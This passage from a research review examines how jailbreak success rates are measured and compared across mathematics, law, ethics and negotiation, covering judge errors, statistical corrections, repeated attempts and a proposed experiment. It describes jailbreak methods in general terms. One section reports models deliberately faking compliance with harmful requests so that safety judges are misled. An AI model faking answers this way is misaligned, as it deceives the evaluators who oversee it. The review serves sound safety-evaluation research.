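None of these moral studies ran the same attack on mathematics. A researcher could use Huang and Zhang's method but replace the everyday cases with dilemmas on which surveys show real disagreement. The user's line, the format and the number of attempts would stay the same, and the moral and arithmetic questions would be matched by how settled the model's answers were. Without that matching, the results might only show that models change less settled answers more easily.

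### Negotiation and other strategic decisions

Of these domains, strategy has the least direct evidence. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a negotiation experiment in which one greedy or hostile model could shift a whole group towards compromise or coalition. This is not clearly a successful attack, because compromising with a greedy member may be a mistake or the best deal available.

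The shopping agents in *CAVEAT* faced deliberate attempts to steer them, but each task had a best purchase, so success was easy to check. A limited search found no controlled attack success rates for negotiations, games or wargames that could be compared with rates on mathematics.

Some attacks on models that negotiate would still be simple to score. If a seller instructs a model not to accept less than £100 and a buyer's message gets it to accept £80, the model has broken its instructions, and a tester can detect this by comparing the price with the limit. If the buyer instead talks the model down from £130 to £110, the model has followed its instructions, and whether it gave away too much depends on what other buyers would have paid.

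## How judging errors distort attack success rates

Most replies to jailbreaks are free text, so a judge has to decide which ones count as successes, whereas a tester can score an attack on a seller's price limit by comparing two numbers. Judges make mistakes, and may make more in one domain than in another. An attack that works equally well on legal and ethical questions could therefore get very different attack success rates (ASRs) in the two domains.

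### Five ways to score a reply

| Method | What counts as a success | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | An answer equal to the key or to the attacker's target | Rejecting a right answer in an unexpected format; accepting a lucky guess |
| Refusal keywords | A reply with none of the phrases on a list of refusals | Accepting nonsense; rejecting a harmful reply that opens with an apology |
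| Trained classifier | A high enough score from a model trained on labelled replies | Misjudging replies unlike its training examples |
| Language-model judge | A "yes" from a general model that follows written instructions | Reacting to tone or framing; missing factual errors |
| Human experts | A "yes" from one expert or from most of a panel | Overlooking details; disagreeing with one another |

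Human experts are also slow and expensive, so most researchers use them only to check an automated judge.

The choice of scoring method can affect the measured success rate more than the choice of attack. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies with refusal keywords, a trained classifier and a language-model judge. One attack translates each request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the language-model judge. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help the attacker.

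The language-model judge was not always the strictest. For an attack that hides the request inside a story, it counted 37.3% of cases as successes, while the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these replies, so they could not tell which judge was closer to the truth.

### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

An empty jailbreak gets past a model's refusal without producing anything useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, became suspicious of high published success rates when they tried to reproduce one. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, but the replies Souly and colleagues got were mostly vague or incoherent.

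They assembled 313 forbidden requests with answers that a person could research online within an hour, so that replies would be easy to check. Their StrongREJECT grader is a language-model judge that first decides whether the reply is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and a program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

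where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore always scores 0. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.25)/2 = 0.5$.

Souly and colleagues compared this grader with the median ratings that five people gave to 1,361 replies. On average, keyword matching scored replies 0.484 higher than people did, while StrongREJECT scored them only 0.012 higher. Keyword matching also ranked attacks poorly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

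The negative correlation arose at least partly because the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals also tended to make the replies worse. Souly and colleagues showed this by trying 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden requests even without a jailbreak, so a jailbreak could only affect the quality of its replies. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower Dolphin's scores.

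StrongREJECT was a big improvement on counting refusals, but its ratings for specificity and convincingness don't measure whether a reply is true, so a legal argument that rests on an invented ruling can score well on both. In experiments on longer reasoning, OpenAI's researchers found that the grader can also give credit for information that a developer's policy allows.

### How well judges agree with people

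In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026), who works at the company Veyon Solutions, tested four automated judges on 596 replies from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with its own trained classifier. Three people had already labelled each reply.

Gao reports each judge's precision (the share of the successes it flags that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it flags). The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that a judge wrongly flags as successes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Gao's figures, which imply that people counted about 45% of the replies as successes.

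| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same replies would have an ASR of 53% or 3%. The last three judges are small general models from 2024, and Gao did not optimise their instructions, so stronger models would probably miss fewer successes. HarmBench built this set of replies to validate its own classifier, so the set may favour that classifier.

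Gao then added harmless framing, such as an educational preface, around harmful replies that the judges had correctly flagged. At least one of four kinds of framing changed the judge's decision in 57% to 100% of cases for the three general models, but in 3.4% for the classifier. Models often surround legal and moral advice with disclaimers and hypotheticals, so a judge with this weakness could miss more successes in those domains than in mathematics.

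Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that judges did even worse on a harder set of replies. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both unaltered and under four kinds of attack. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies that a version of the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. Four other judges assessed a sample of 2,746, half of which people had labelled harmful. The average accuracy of the four was between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it varied by attack, model and category of harm.

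In the published counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. The paper gives the share as 78%, apparently by mistake, since it also reports fewer replies at higher harm ratings. People labelled replies by how far the model complied, not by whether the content was correct, so computer code that would never run could count as harmful.

These near-chance results may not hold for all replies, because the initial selection removed most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals. The four judges may also share weaknesses with the grader that made the selection, which would make them especially inaccurate on the replies it wrongly flagged. Nobody labelled the replies the grader did not flag, so the study can't estimate how many successes judges miss. It does show that a flagged reply can be weak evidence of a successful attack.

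*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) gives a more favourable comparison. Mu, an independent researcher, tested six judging methods on two sets of labelled replies, using the same recent language model for the five methods that needed one. On the first set, which had 400 replies, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time. The best method, JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed 92.3% of the time, although its developers had also created that set.

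The second set excludes refusals and has 330 replies, 73 of which people judged successful. JADES was 95.2% accurate on this set. However, accuracy makes judges look better than they are here, because a judge that rejected every reply would be right 78% of the time. A method that asks for a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the replies it flagged were successful.

Schwinn et al. and Mu could both be right, because they gave the judges different replies. A judge's error rates depend on the replies it evaluates, so the rates from one task domain may not apply in another.

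### Judges of open-ended writing

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared judges across subjects. Its test system, RobustJudge, gives a language-model judge a good reference answer and a poor answer with text an attacker added to win the judge's approval. The attack succeeds if the judge fails to prefer the reference. The table shows success rates averaged over three attacks and four judges.

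| Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Summarising text or code, and writing code | 61.7% to 74.0% |
| Translating code | 44.9% |
| Translating between human languages | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and knowledge questions | 28.3% to 30.9% |

Li and colleagues suggest that judges of summaries must weigh partly subjective qualities, such as fluency and relevance, which a poor summary can imitate. A mathematics answer leaves less room for this because it is either correct or not.

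The attacks' success rates also varied widely between judges. On mathematics, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% against Mistral-7B. A tester who used Mistral-7B to judge mathematics and a better judge for summaries could easily find the opposite pattern.

The measure also counts cases where the judge would have preferred the poor answer even without an attack. Judges probably make more such mistakes on summaries than on mathematics, which could explain part of the gap. These mistakes can't explain the whole gap, because a judge that chose at random would fail only 50% of the time.

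These results suggest that judging would be less reliable in law and strategy, because a legal memo or a negotiating plan is more like a summary than an arithmetic problem. However, Li and colleagues did not test disputed legal, ethical or strategic questions, and their attacks targeted the judge, whereas an ordinary jailbreak targets the model that writes the reply. Ordinary differences in style can also affect judges' ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had three models rate answers from 1 to 10, and rewriting the answers in a fearful tone lowered their ratings by 0.44 to 1.95 points, although the rewriting was meant to preserve the information.

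### Harmful-sounding but false answers

Some models respond to harmful requests with answers that only appear to help. In one case, QwQ-32B wrote plausible instructions for making chemicals that do not exist. The attacker gets nothing useful, but a judge may still record the attack as a success.

Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, first tested how willing models are to fake compliance with harmful requests. They gave more than 80 models such requests and an explicit choice to refuse, comply or write a fake answer. Many models often chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers found no clear explanation for these differences, which appeared even between models from the same developer.

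They then told the models to write fakes and submitted the results to common judges. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and every judge mistook some of them for real successes, even StrongREJECT using GPT-5-mini, a fairly capable model. Llama Guard, a trained classifier, did best, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss genuinely harmful replies as well. The tests don't measure how often models write fakes without being told to.

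Mathematics makes deliberate errors easier to detect. Panfilov and colleagues used EvilMath, the set of school problems reworded to sound harmful. They kept the problems that a model had solved in a harmless wording. They also told the model to give false answers to harmful questions. A wrong answer to the harmful wording was therefore very likely deliberate.

The researchers used these cases to test probes of a model's internal activity. The probes separated deliberate errors from correct answers well in several larger models but poorly in smaller ones. On real harmful requests, the probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers that three larger models were instructed to give, and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers.

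A model that has learned to refuse moral advice might likewise respond to a jailbreak with deliberately bad advice. The reader would have no answer key to check the advice against and might mistake it for a sincere but unusual opinion. A probe could help, but Panfilov and colleagues did not test probes on moral questions, and probing requires access to the model's internals.

### How errors change the reported rate

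A judge reports real successes that it recognises and failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the rate that the judge reports is

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{recall} \times \theta + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-\theta)$$

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 40% on both legal and ethical questions. On the legal questions, the judge has a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 5%:

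$$0.65 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.29$$

On the ethical questions, its recall is 0.97 and its false-positive rate is 15%:

$$0.97 \times 0.40 + 0.15 \times 0.60 = 0.478$$

The judge reports 29% for law and about 48% for ethics. The gap of nearly 19 points comes entirely from its errors.

Judging errors can also reverse a ranking. If the true success rate on the legal questions were 50%, the measured rate would be 35%, and law would still look more resistant than ethics even though the attack worked better on the legal questions.

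False positives accumulate over repeated attempts just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. If these errors are independent, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts at each. Schwinn and colleagues may have seen this effect with Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 random variations of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

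### Estimating the true rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, she can rearrange the formula:

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

This gives $(0.29-0.05)/(0.65-0.05) = 40\%$ for the legal questions and $(0.478-0.15)/(0.97-0.15) = 40\%$ for the ethical questions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and estimates the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample.

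Gao and Schwinn et al. use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but does not add back the successes the judge missed. The result is about 44% for Gao's classifier, which misses few successes, close to the true 45%, but only 29% for Phi-3.5-mini.

Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. With a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 15%, precision is 81% when the attack truly succeeds 40% of the time, but only 42% when it succeeds 10% of the time. A tester who measured precision in a domain where attacks often succeed, then used it to adjust the success rate in a domain where they rarely do, would therefore correct too little.

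The full correction assumes that the judge flags real successes more often than failures. It also becomes unstable when the judge flags both at similar rates, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. In Gao's test, Qwen2.5-3B flagged 5.9% of real successes and 0.6% of failures, so a change of one percentage point in the observed attack success rate would move the corrected rate by about 19 points.

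A judge that recognises no successes would report a 0% success rate however many there were. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of customer transactions handled by AI agents, concludes that nobody can use a report of 0% to put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

The correction also requires error rates that apply to the replies being judged. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's errors from 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The labelled sample had no pairs in which people wrote both items. The paper assumes that the same error rates apply to those pairs, which it calls plausible but untested. Using error rates from mathematics to correct a success rate in ethics would require a much stronger assumption.

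### When the true labels are disputed

Measuring a judge's recall and false-positive rate requires knowing which attacks really succeeded. If experts disagree about that, the measured rates depend on whose labels are used.

Suppose an attack is meant to make a model give worse moral advice, and a judge flags 48 of 100 replies as successes. Two experts then label all 100 replies.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
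|---|---|---|
| Replies the expert considers successful | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 36 | 42 |
| Judge's recall | 36/40 = 90% | 42/60 = 70% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 12/60 = 20% | 6/40 = 15% |
| Corrected success rate | 40% | 60% |

The correction returns each expert's own success rate and does not show which expert is right. If the judge flags 55% of a new set of similar replies, the corrected rate is 50% with A's labels and about 73% with B's. Averaging the two rates would hide the experts' disagreement.

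The correction is still useful if the success rule does not depend on the disputed question. For example, an attacker may want the model to side with the landlord. Experts who disagree about who should win can usually agree on which side the reply takes, though the study of Reddit dilemmas found that even this is sometimes unclear. A tester can then correct the rate at which the attack changes verdicts, but not the rate at which it makes them worse.

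### Labelled samples and panels

The most useful remedy is to have people label a random sample of replies in each domain. The sample must include replies the judge did not flag, since otherwise it can't show how many successes the judge missed.

Suppose human labellers find 100 successful attacks in the law domain, and the judge flagged 65 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall runs from about 55% to 74%. With an observed ASR of 29% and a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the corrected ASR could be from 35% to 48%. If the attack succeeds only 10% of the time, finding 100 successes would take about 1,000 labelled replies, so precise corrections require more labelling for attacks that seldom work.

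Panels of experts can catch an individual's mistakes. In Gao's study, two people checked 80 harmful replies with added framing and disagreed about five. On review, all five were still harmful, and in two cases an opening refusal had misled one annotator. Specialist knowledge also matters, because someone without chemistry training can't tell a real recipe from a convincing fake. On contested questions, a panel mainly shows how much experts disagree.

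Several automated judges are cheaper than a human panel, but they help only if they make different mistakes. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges often made the same errors. Averaging several judges' scores did not clearly match human ratings, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had got wrong.

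Schwinn and colleagues also selected the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This may be sensible for comparing attacks on harmful requests, but in ethics or law the same selection would tend to remove the contested questions that the tester wanted to study.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge may miss a mistake on its own but recognise it when another model points it out. In a debate, one model defends an answer, another criticises it, and a weaker model decides which is right.

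*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on code and logic tasks that a program can check. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model advises the judge unopposed. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and debate made no difference. Those judges also checked claims much less often once a critic joined, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves.

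One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A tester with a limited budget could therefore ask a strong model for one critique of each reply and spend the rest on human labels.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training models to debate made the judge more accurate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to the paper, earlier research on debate had mixed results, and hiding a text from the judge may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability between judge and debaters. It also cites a study in which GPT-3.5 successfully judged debates between stronger models on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

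All these tasks have known answers, so the researchers could measure whether debate made the judge more accurate. On a contested question, a critic can still point out an invented ruling or a misquoted contract, and the judge can check it. But if the two sides disagree about how much a broken promise matters, the judge has nothing to check and may favour the better advocate, as the models deciding disputed appeals often did.

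## How to compare success rates between domains

Even with a perfect judge, attack success rates (ASRs) from mathematics and ethics may not be comparable. The tester may have allowed more attempts in one domain, chosen questions that the model refuses less firmly, or counted different things as success. Researchers have made similar mistakes when comparing attacks, some large enough to change which attack looked stronger.

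### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities the two rates estimate are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate estimates its probability accurately. A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, even if both figures were accurate. The new drug could look better even if the two were equally good, and enrolling more patients would not help.

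Comparing a success rate from mathematics with one from ethics requires checking the success criterion, the distribution of goals and the attack conditions behind each rate.

The success criterion has to mean the same thing in both domains. For both arithmetic problems and moral dilemmas, a tester can count an attack as successful if the model answers a question it had learned to refuse, or if it switches to an answer the attacker chose in advance. Counting wrong answers works only for arithmetic, because moral dilemmas have no answer key.

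The distribution of requests is harder to match across domains. Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies comparing kinds of harm rarely make the requests equally difficult. A benchmark might use easy requests for adult content and difficult ones for hate speech. They accept the comparison if both sets represent what users really ask, because the difference in success rates then describes how the model behaves in actual use, though it doesn't show that the model is inherently weaker on one subject. To test for that, a tester could compare mathematics and moral questions that the model refuses equally firmly without an attack.

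The attack conditions include the number of attempts, the model's settings and what the attacker knows about the model. These are the easiest to keep the same, though published studies often don't.

Success rates can mislead if the test set includes requests the model was allowed to answer. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for their benchmark's requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten of these requests and found that answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed, so the high rate is poor evidence that the models broke the policy. A set of "refused moral questions" could have the same fault if it included questions about etiquette that the refusal training never covered. The tester also has to correct for the judge's errors separately in each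 domain.

The procedure can differ between domains. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of testing for toxic speech in Canada, where the definition should be the same in English and French but the tests must differ. Likewise, a program could check whether a model answered a sum while a person checks its reply to a dilemma, as long as both use the same definition of an answer.

### Why the number of attempts matters

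One study compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the attack with the higher rate had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the other had one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

Giving both domains the same number of attempts avoids this mistake, but it does not make the number unimportant. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time in both mathematics and ethics. In mathematics, every question has the same 10% chance of yielding, so the ASR for ten attempts is

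$$1-0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

In ethics, the attack always succeeds on one question in ten and never on the rest, so its success rate is 10% whether each question gets one attempt or ten. The other domain also has a 10% success rate with one attempt, but its rate rises to 65% with ten.

Real sets of questions probably lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of chances over questions with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected ASR for $N$ attempts is then

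$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The table applies this formula to two distributions with an average chance of 10% and adds the two extremes.

| Chance of success on each question | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every question | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
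| Varies moderately ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=9$) | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| Near zero on most, high on a few ($\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.9$) | 10% | 26% | 41% |
| 100% on one in ten, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For large $N$, the share of questions that still resist shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many questions have a chance close to zero, so extra attempts help slowly. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are consistent with the table.)

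Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on 159 harmful requests. On GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower success rate than a trained attack on the first attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained attack. They also used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimated each request's chance of success separately, had an average error of 12.0 points. It treats a request with no success in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed.

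*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also attributes the growth of success over repeated attempts to how the chance of success on a single attempt varies between questions. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) predicts that jailbreak success does not follow a clean power law. Until researchers settle this, a tester who wants to know the success rate over 100 attempts should make 100 attempts on at least some questions in each domain.

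Chouldechova and colleagues changed the spread of chances within a single model, Llama 2 13B, by raising its temperature, a setting that makes replies more random. The ASR for one attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR for 49 attempts rose. Many requests had become less likely to succeed, but others had gone from practically no chance of success to a small one. Changing the subject could have a similar effect, for example if a model refuses algebra requests about equally firmly but varies a lot in how firmly it refuses moral questions.

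### Baselines and stricter rules

Repeating a harmful request without a jailbreak can look like an effective attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues' benchmark to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at high temperature and without a jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original benchmark had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a tester who allows 50 attempts with a jailbreak should also make 50 without one.

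Changing how attacks use their attempts can also reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that hides the request in a story and one that repeatedly rewrites it. On Vicuna, a small open model, the story attack first scored 32% and the rewriting attack 64%. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the scores were 66% and 16%. The rewriting attack also had only one starting point in the second test, down from five, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

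Some researchers require a success to be repeatable. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge rated it harmful in ten out of ten evaluations. This lowered ASRs by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single evaluation. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so it came entirely from inconsistency in the judge. The stricter criterion did not change the ranking of the attacks, though the test set had only ten requests.

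In the invented example, each attempt has a 10% chance of success on any mathematics question, while in ethics every attempt succeeds on a tenth of the questions and none succeeds on the rest. Mathematics looks far more vulnerable if one success in ten attempts is enough. But if all ten must succeed, the ASR is practically zero in mathematics and 10% in ethics, so ethics looks more vulnerable. A good comparison would therefore report the ASR for one attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts, and state how many attempts must succeed for a question to count as a success.

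### Three measures of transfer

Once the rates are comparable, the simplest measure of transfer is the difference between an attack's success rates in mathematics and ethics. This difference is the error from using the mathematics rate to predict the ethics rate.

With several attacks, the tester can also calculate the rank correlation of their success rates between the domains. It is high if the attacks that work best on mathematics also work best on ethics, even if all the rates are lower on ethics.

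A third measure is the chance that an attack works in ethics given that it worked in mathematics. The tester has to decide in advance what counts as working. In the invented results below, an attack counts as working if it succeeds on at least half the questions.

| | Mathematics | Ethics, case 1 | Ethics, case 2 | Ethics, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Attack B | 70% | 35% | 40% | 70% |
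| Attack C | 60% | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Attack D | 40% | 10% | 70% | 55% |
| Attack E | 30% | 5% | 80% | 65% |
| Mean difference from mathematics | | −32 points | 0 points | +10 points |
| Rank correlation with mathematics | | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| Attacks that worked on mathematics and also work on ethics | | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In case 1, the mathematics results rank the attacks correctly but overstate every success rate by 25 to 35 percentage points. They would help a tester choose which attack to study first, but would be a poor estimate of the risk.

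In case 2, the mean difference is zero because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Attack A's success rate is 50 percentage points lower on ethics than on mathematics, and attack E's is 50 points higher. Testers should therefore report the difference for each attack as well as the mean.

In case 3, the mathematics results did not help to predict which attacks would work on ethics. Every attack that worked on mathematics also worked on ethics, but so did D and E, which failed on mathematics. The tester should compare the chance of success on ethics for attacks that worked on mathematics with the chance for those that failed. If the two are equal, the mathematics test had no predictive value at this threshold.

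The difference in rates is the most useful of the three measures for someone who has tested attacks only on mathematics and wants to know how often one would succeed on ethics. The rank correlation shows only whether an attack that ranks high in one domain tends to rank high in the other, and a precise estimate requires many attacks. With 12 attacks and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 30 attacks, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.85. These intervals would be too narrow if several of the attacks were versions of the same one.

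### The closest existing design

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 24 requests for each of 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. They applied the same attacks to every kind of harm and reported results for 11 of them. They also sent every request without an attack under the same conditions, which gives each kind of harm its own baseline. Overall, the attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%, with the largest increases for violent crime and weapons.

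The researchers made some effort to match the requests for difficulty. They tested a large pool of requests on 12 models and kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely. They then took the 75 requests of each kind that the most models had handled safely, and two people chose 24 of these. This is better than writing a separate list for each topic and assuming that the lists are equally hard.

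The benchmark's rule for an unsafe reply differs between kinds of harm. It generally scores whether a reply treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out, but for privacy and sexual content it scores only the help. A gap between privacy and violent crime could therefore come partly from the scoring. Also, with only 24 requests, a test of one attack on one model could reliably detect a gap between two kinds of harm only if it were nearly 40 percentage points or more.

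Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when not attacked. Maple and colleagues suggest, as one possible reason among several, that the models may have refused because they recognised the style of a jailbreak. A model could do this more readily with an oddly worded sum than with an oddly worded dilemma. The attack would then seem weaker on mathematics for reasons unrelated to how well the model resists it on ordinary-looking text.

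The benchmark leaves out financial, legal, medical and electoral advice. Its safety standard allows full answers on these subjects if the model adds a disclaimer, so there is no real refusal to bypass.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could start an experiment on transfer by training one model to refuse five topics (pseudo-alignment). Only some of the topics would have questions with an answer key.

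| Domain | Questions | Answer key | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Word problems | Yes | |
| Settled law | Cases on which lawyers agree | Yes | Subject |
| Hard legal cases | Appeals that divided the judges | No | Answer key |
| Moral dilemmas | Dilemmas on which surveys show real disagreement | No | Subject |
| Negotiation advice | What to offer, given the facts and the client's aims | No | Subject and type of answer |

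Researchers would use the same number of training examples for each topic and test the model on questions that weren't in the training data. Before any attack, they would check that the model refuses all five topics about equally often, and train it further on any topic where it doesn't. They would also check that it still answers questions on other subjects.

Training the model on all five topics together could teach it a single refusal behavior, which would make transfer look stronger than it is for refusals learned separately. A second version of the experiment could use five copies of the model, each trained to refuse a different topic. If attacks transfer well in the first version and badly in the second, the shared training is the likely reason.

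Both versions would use the same attacks with the same number of attempts. Twelve attacks from different families would be a reasonable minimum, and 30 would be much better for measuring rank correlation. The researchers should tune the attacks on a sixth subject, such as geography, so that no attack has an advantage in one of the five domains. Maple and colleagues took a similar precaution by choosing each attack's settings on about 15 requests that they left out of the results.

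Each question also needs two controls, the original wording and a harmless rewording, with the same number of attempts as the attacks. The main outcome is whether the model answers the question it was trained to refuse. For mathematics and settled law, the researchers could also score whether the answers are correct, but they should report this separately because they can't score correctness the same way in the other three domains.

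A separate arm would test answer-changing attacks on the original model, which answers all five kinds of question freely. Every question would offer two options, such as two possible offers in a negotiation. The researchers would ask each question about 20 times to find the model's usual answer and how often it gives that answer. The attack would try to get the model to choose the other option. The researchers would then add the same lines to the questions in every domain, such as a statement that the user disagrees, and measure how much more often the model chooses the other option than it did without them.

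The researchers should match the questions in this arm across domains by how consistent the model's answers are, and use the same question format in every domain.

### How many questions the experiment needs

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 50% of mathematics questions and 60% of moral dilemmas. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers need about

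$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 385$$

independent questions in each domain. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The brackets on the right contain the variance of a single result in each domain, and the denominator is the squared difference. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

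*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for paired comparisons, in which two models answer the same questions. Pairing usually reduces the number of questions a test needs, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Pairing helps when comparing an attack with its control, but not when comparing domains, because an algebra problem has no natural counterpart among moral dilemmas.

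Several features of the experiment raise the number above 385:

- Subtracting a control adds noise. If a harmless rewording changes 20% of answers in each domain and its effects are independent of the attack's, detecting the same 10-point gap takes about 640 questions per domain.
- Five domains form ten pairs. A strict correction for ten comparisons raises the 385 to about 650.
- Similar questions count for less. If the researchers write five questions about each court case and the results within a case have a correlation of 0.5, 385 questions are worth only about 130 independent ones.

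Repeated attempts on the same question cannot replace additional questions. As *evalci* notes, treating repeated samples as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. If attacks have the same chance of succeeding on every question, ten attempts on one question are as informative about the single-attempt ASR as one attempt on each of ten questions. But if attacks on each question either always succeed or always fail, attempts after the first add no information.

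Running 12 attacks ten times each on 385 questions in each of five domains would produce 231,000 replies in the refusal arm alone, and the two controls would add 38,500. An automated grader would have to score most of them, and people would label a sample from each domain. Finding 385 suitable hard cases may be the most difficult part, because each must be a separate dispute on which judges disagreed.

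A statistical model could analyse all the single-attempt results together. For attack $a$ on question $q$ in domain $d$, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\mu+A_a+D_d+I_{ad}+u_q$$

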